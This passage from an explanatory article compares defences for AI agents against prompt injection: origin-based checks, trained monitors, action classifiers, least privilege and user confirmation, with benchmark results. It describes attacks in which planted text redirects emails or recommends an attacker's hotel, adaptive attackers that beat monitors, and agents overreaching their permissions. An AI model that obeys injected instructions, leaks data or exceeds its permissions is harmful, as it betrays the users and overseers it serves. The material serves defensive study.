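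2. When the request arrives, a language model called the router reads it and identifies Lily as a named source. The router can also use the user's contact list, but it never sees the emails, documents or web pages that could contain an injection.
3. As the agent works, a simple program labels each text by origin. The email system has verified the sender of Lily's message, so the program labels it as hers. It labels the body of the document as untrusted, because anyone could have written in it.
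4. The agent proposes to email the summary to the address in Lily's message. A second program finds that exact address in a trusted text and allows the email.

Suppose the document also contains an instruction to send the summary to a different address. The agent may obey, but the program blocks the email because that address appears only in untrusted text. Pretending to be Lily doesn't help the attacker either, because the message carries the attacker's own verified address.

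No language model takes part in the final check, so rewording the injection can't make a blocked address acceptable. Spreading the attack over many steps doesn't work either, because the address still comes from text the attacker wrote. The program labels each text once, on arrival, and nothing the agent later thinks or writes changes the label. ROPE also checks what the agent saves in the user's trusted records, so an attacker's address can't become trusted that way.

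Ma and colleagues replayed about 250 of AgentLAB's staged task injections on each of three models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 70% on Qwen3-235B and 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, none succeeded. MELON, the defence that runs the agent twice, kept the rate at or below 0.4%. But agents using MELON completed only 14% to 27% of the users' tasks during these attacks, while agents using ROPE completed 41% to 47%.

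The next table shows the drop in task completion on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans as they learn more. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the success rate of a static injection.

| Agent's model | No defence | MELON | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7%, 49.6% | 11.7%, 2.8% | 36.7%, 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 37.4% | 11.7%, 1.8% | 45.0%, 0.3% |
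| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7%, 50.8% | 5.0%, 1.3% | 21.7%, 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0%, 61.8% | 11.7%, 2.6% | 45.0%, 0.2% |

ROPE lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8 to 20 percentage points. Revising each injection over six rounds barely helped an attacker get past it. On the simpler AgentDojo benchmark, revision raised the attack success rate by at most 0.4 points.

### What an origin check can't see

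ROPE let through 51 of about 3,400 static attacks across both benchmarks. In 23 of them, the agent made no harmful tool call but recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user. In another 21, it sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, for example, a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. ROPE checks an email's recipients but not its wording. So if the office manager had asked the agent to reply to the supplier, ROPE would not have stopped it from including the company's prices.

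In the other seven cases, the user's request left a sensitive value to come entirely from text that an attacker could write. Requests like these also cause most of ROPE's false alarms, accounting for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something. In one ordinary task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it can't distinguish a genuine account number in an untrusted document from one that an attacker put there.

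ROPE doesn't depend on the agent reasoning well, but it does need a good router, the model that can relax its default rules. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed the rules much more often, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to relax any rule reduced the rate to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks. ROPE also relies on email systems and other platforms to verify identities and pass them to the agent's software, and many platforms do this only in part.

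### A separate memory for risk

An origin check offers no protection against a malicious user, because it trusts the user's request. The monitor that Wang and colleagues trained against tool-chaining attacks covers this case. It has two parts, both running on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. A memory manager keeps short notes on the user's intent, sensitive data and signs of an attack. A judge then approves or blocks each proposed action:

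new notes = M(old notes, latest step)

decision = J(proposed action, new notes).

The judge doesn't reread the whole history, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. In training, the memory manager was rewarded for the judge's correct decisions on later turns as well as the current one, with each further turn counting a quarter as much as the one before. This rewards it for keeping details that become important only later.

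The table shows how versions of the monitor performed against tool-chaining attacks on an agent running GPT-5.1. Without a monitor, every attack in this test succeeded.

| Version | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge that reads the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Notes and judge, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

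The untrained version stopped every attack by blocking everything. The percentages fit a test of about 24 attacks and 18 ordinary tasks, so 8.3% probably means two attacks succeeded.

The trained monitor reduced the success rate of staged injections in tool results from 93–98% to zero on three models, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by less than 3 points. MELON also stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 59% succeeded against it on Qwen3-235B. MELON did far better in Ma and colleagues' tests, possibly because they replayed finished attacks, while Wang and colleagues used an attacker that fitted its text to each run. ROPE's attack success rate of zero also comes from replayed attacks, but the origin argument gives a reason to expect that result to hold.

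Wang and colleagues then let the attacker adapt to the monitor. A malicious user who knew the monitor's instructions succeeded 12.5% of the time. They also had Codex, running GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort, rewrite the attack. It succeeded 16.7% of the time when Codex could read the judge's reasons for each rejection, and 25% when it could also read the notes.

In one successful attack, the user wanted the agent to delete a confidential strategy document. The request described the file as an outdated copy and explained in advance why it was marked confidential and why two colleagues still had access. Nothing in the run contradicted this, so the monitor accepted it.

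Attackers who could only plant text in tool results never succeeded, even when they could read the notes. They couldn't change the user's request, so the monitor could always compare the injected instructions with that request. But the training data included the same kinds of attack as the tests, so the monitor may be weaker against new ones.

### Classifiers on both sides of the agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two classifiers that protect its coding agent. An input probe scans tool results and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. An action classifier then checks risky tool calls against the user's request and a list of dangerous actions.

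The action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to make an action look safe. It also removes tool results, so planted text can't reach the classifier directly. If text on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown site, the classifier can block the upload without identifying the cause.

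Anthropic measured the effect of these safeguards for the Opus 5 system card. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and setting | Safeguards tested | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
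| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Probes and action classifier | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Opus 5, browser | Probes and action classifier | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the browser, both layers together stopped all but one of roughly 400 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 4.8. With both layers, the success rate was 0.08% whether thinking was on or off, compared with 17.8% for thinking off without them. Probes alone helped much less, especially in computer use, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one more scenario with probes than without. The action classifier may explain the better browser results, but Anthropic didn't test each layer separately in the same setting.

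These results don't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had practised against both layers. Anthropic doesn't report that the red-teamers revised their browser attacks after seeing the safeguards at work.

Other tests suggest that the quality of the classifiers matters a lot. For Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic found that its original safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, searched for attacks that the action classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate test set.

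The action classifier also makes mistakes without an attacker. It works in two stages, and a slower stage that reasons at length reviews whatever the fast first stage flags. Anthropic measured both on real and synthetic actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
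| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also approves some dangerous actions the first had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up on long tasks. If each of 200 harmless tool calls carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 55%. Claude Code therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block, and asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

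### Giving the agent less power

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its task. The office manager's agent could have permission to email colleagues but not outsiders. With that limit, it couldn't email the prices to the supplier even if it were completely hijacked, although it might still leak them through a web form if it could submit one.

Deciding in advance what a task will need is difficult. Tool Filter, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts the agent to a set of tools chosen at the start. On AgentDyn, it kept attack success at or below 7%, but agents completed at most 8.3% of their tasks, compared with 37% to 65% without it. AgentDyn's tasks often require unplanned steps, so the drop in completion should be smaller for routine work.

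A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need outside access.

Users don't necessarily write good rules themselves. Among the first 94 eligible participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points.

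### How well do people confirm actions?

Asking the user before each risky action is an unreliable last defence because people often approve things they shouldn't. In the same experiment, participants who decided case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions that the software showed them.

Anthropic found even weaker scrutiny among 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A longer run can therefore weaken human oversight as well as give an attacker more chances.

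Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request didn't make the effects of the action clear. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do.

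*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the relevant information. If the agent asks the office manager to approve an email to a colleague, the request may not show that the attachment contains text copied from the price comparison.

Software also shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. It recommends making an action's consequences clearer, including whether the user can undo the action.

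Users might pay more attention if they received fewer, more informative requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. But a plan can't reveal an injection the agent hasn't yet encountered, so the user would still need to confirm later changes, such as a new recipient.
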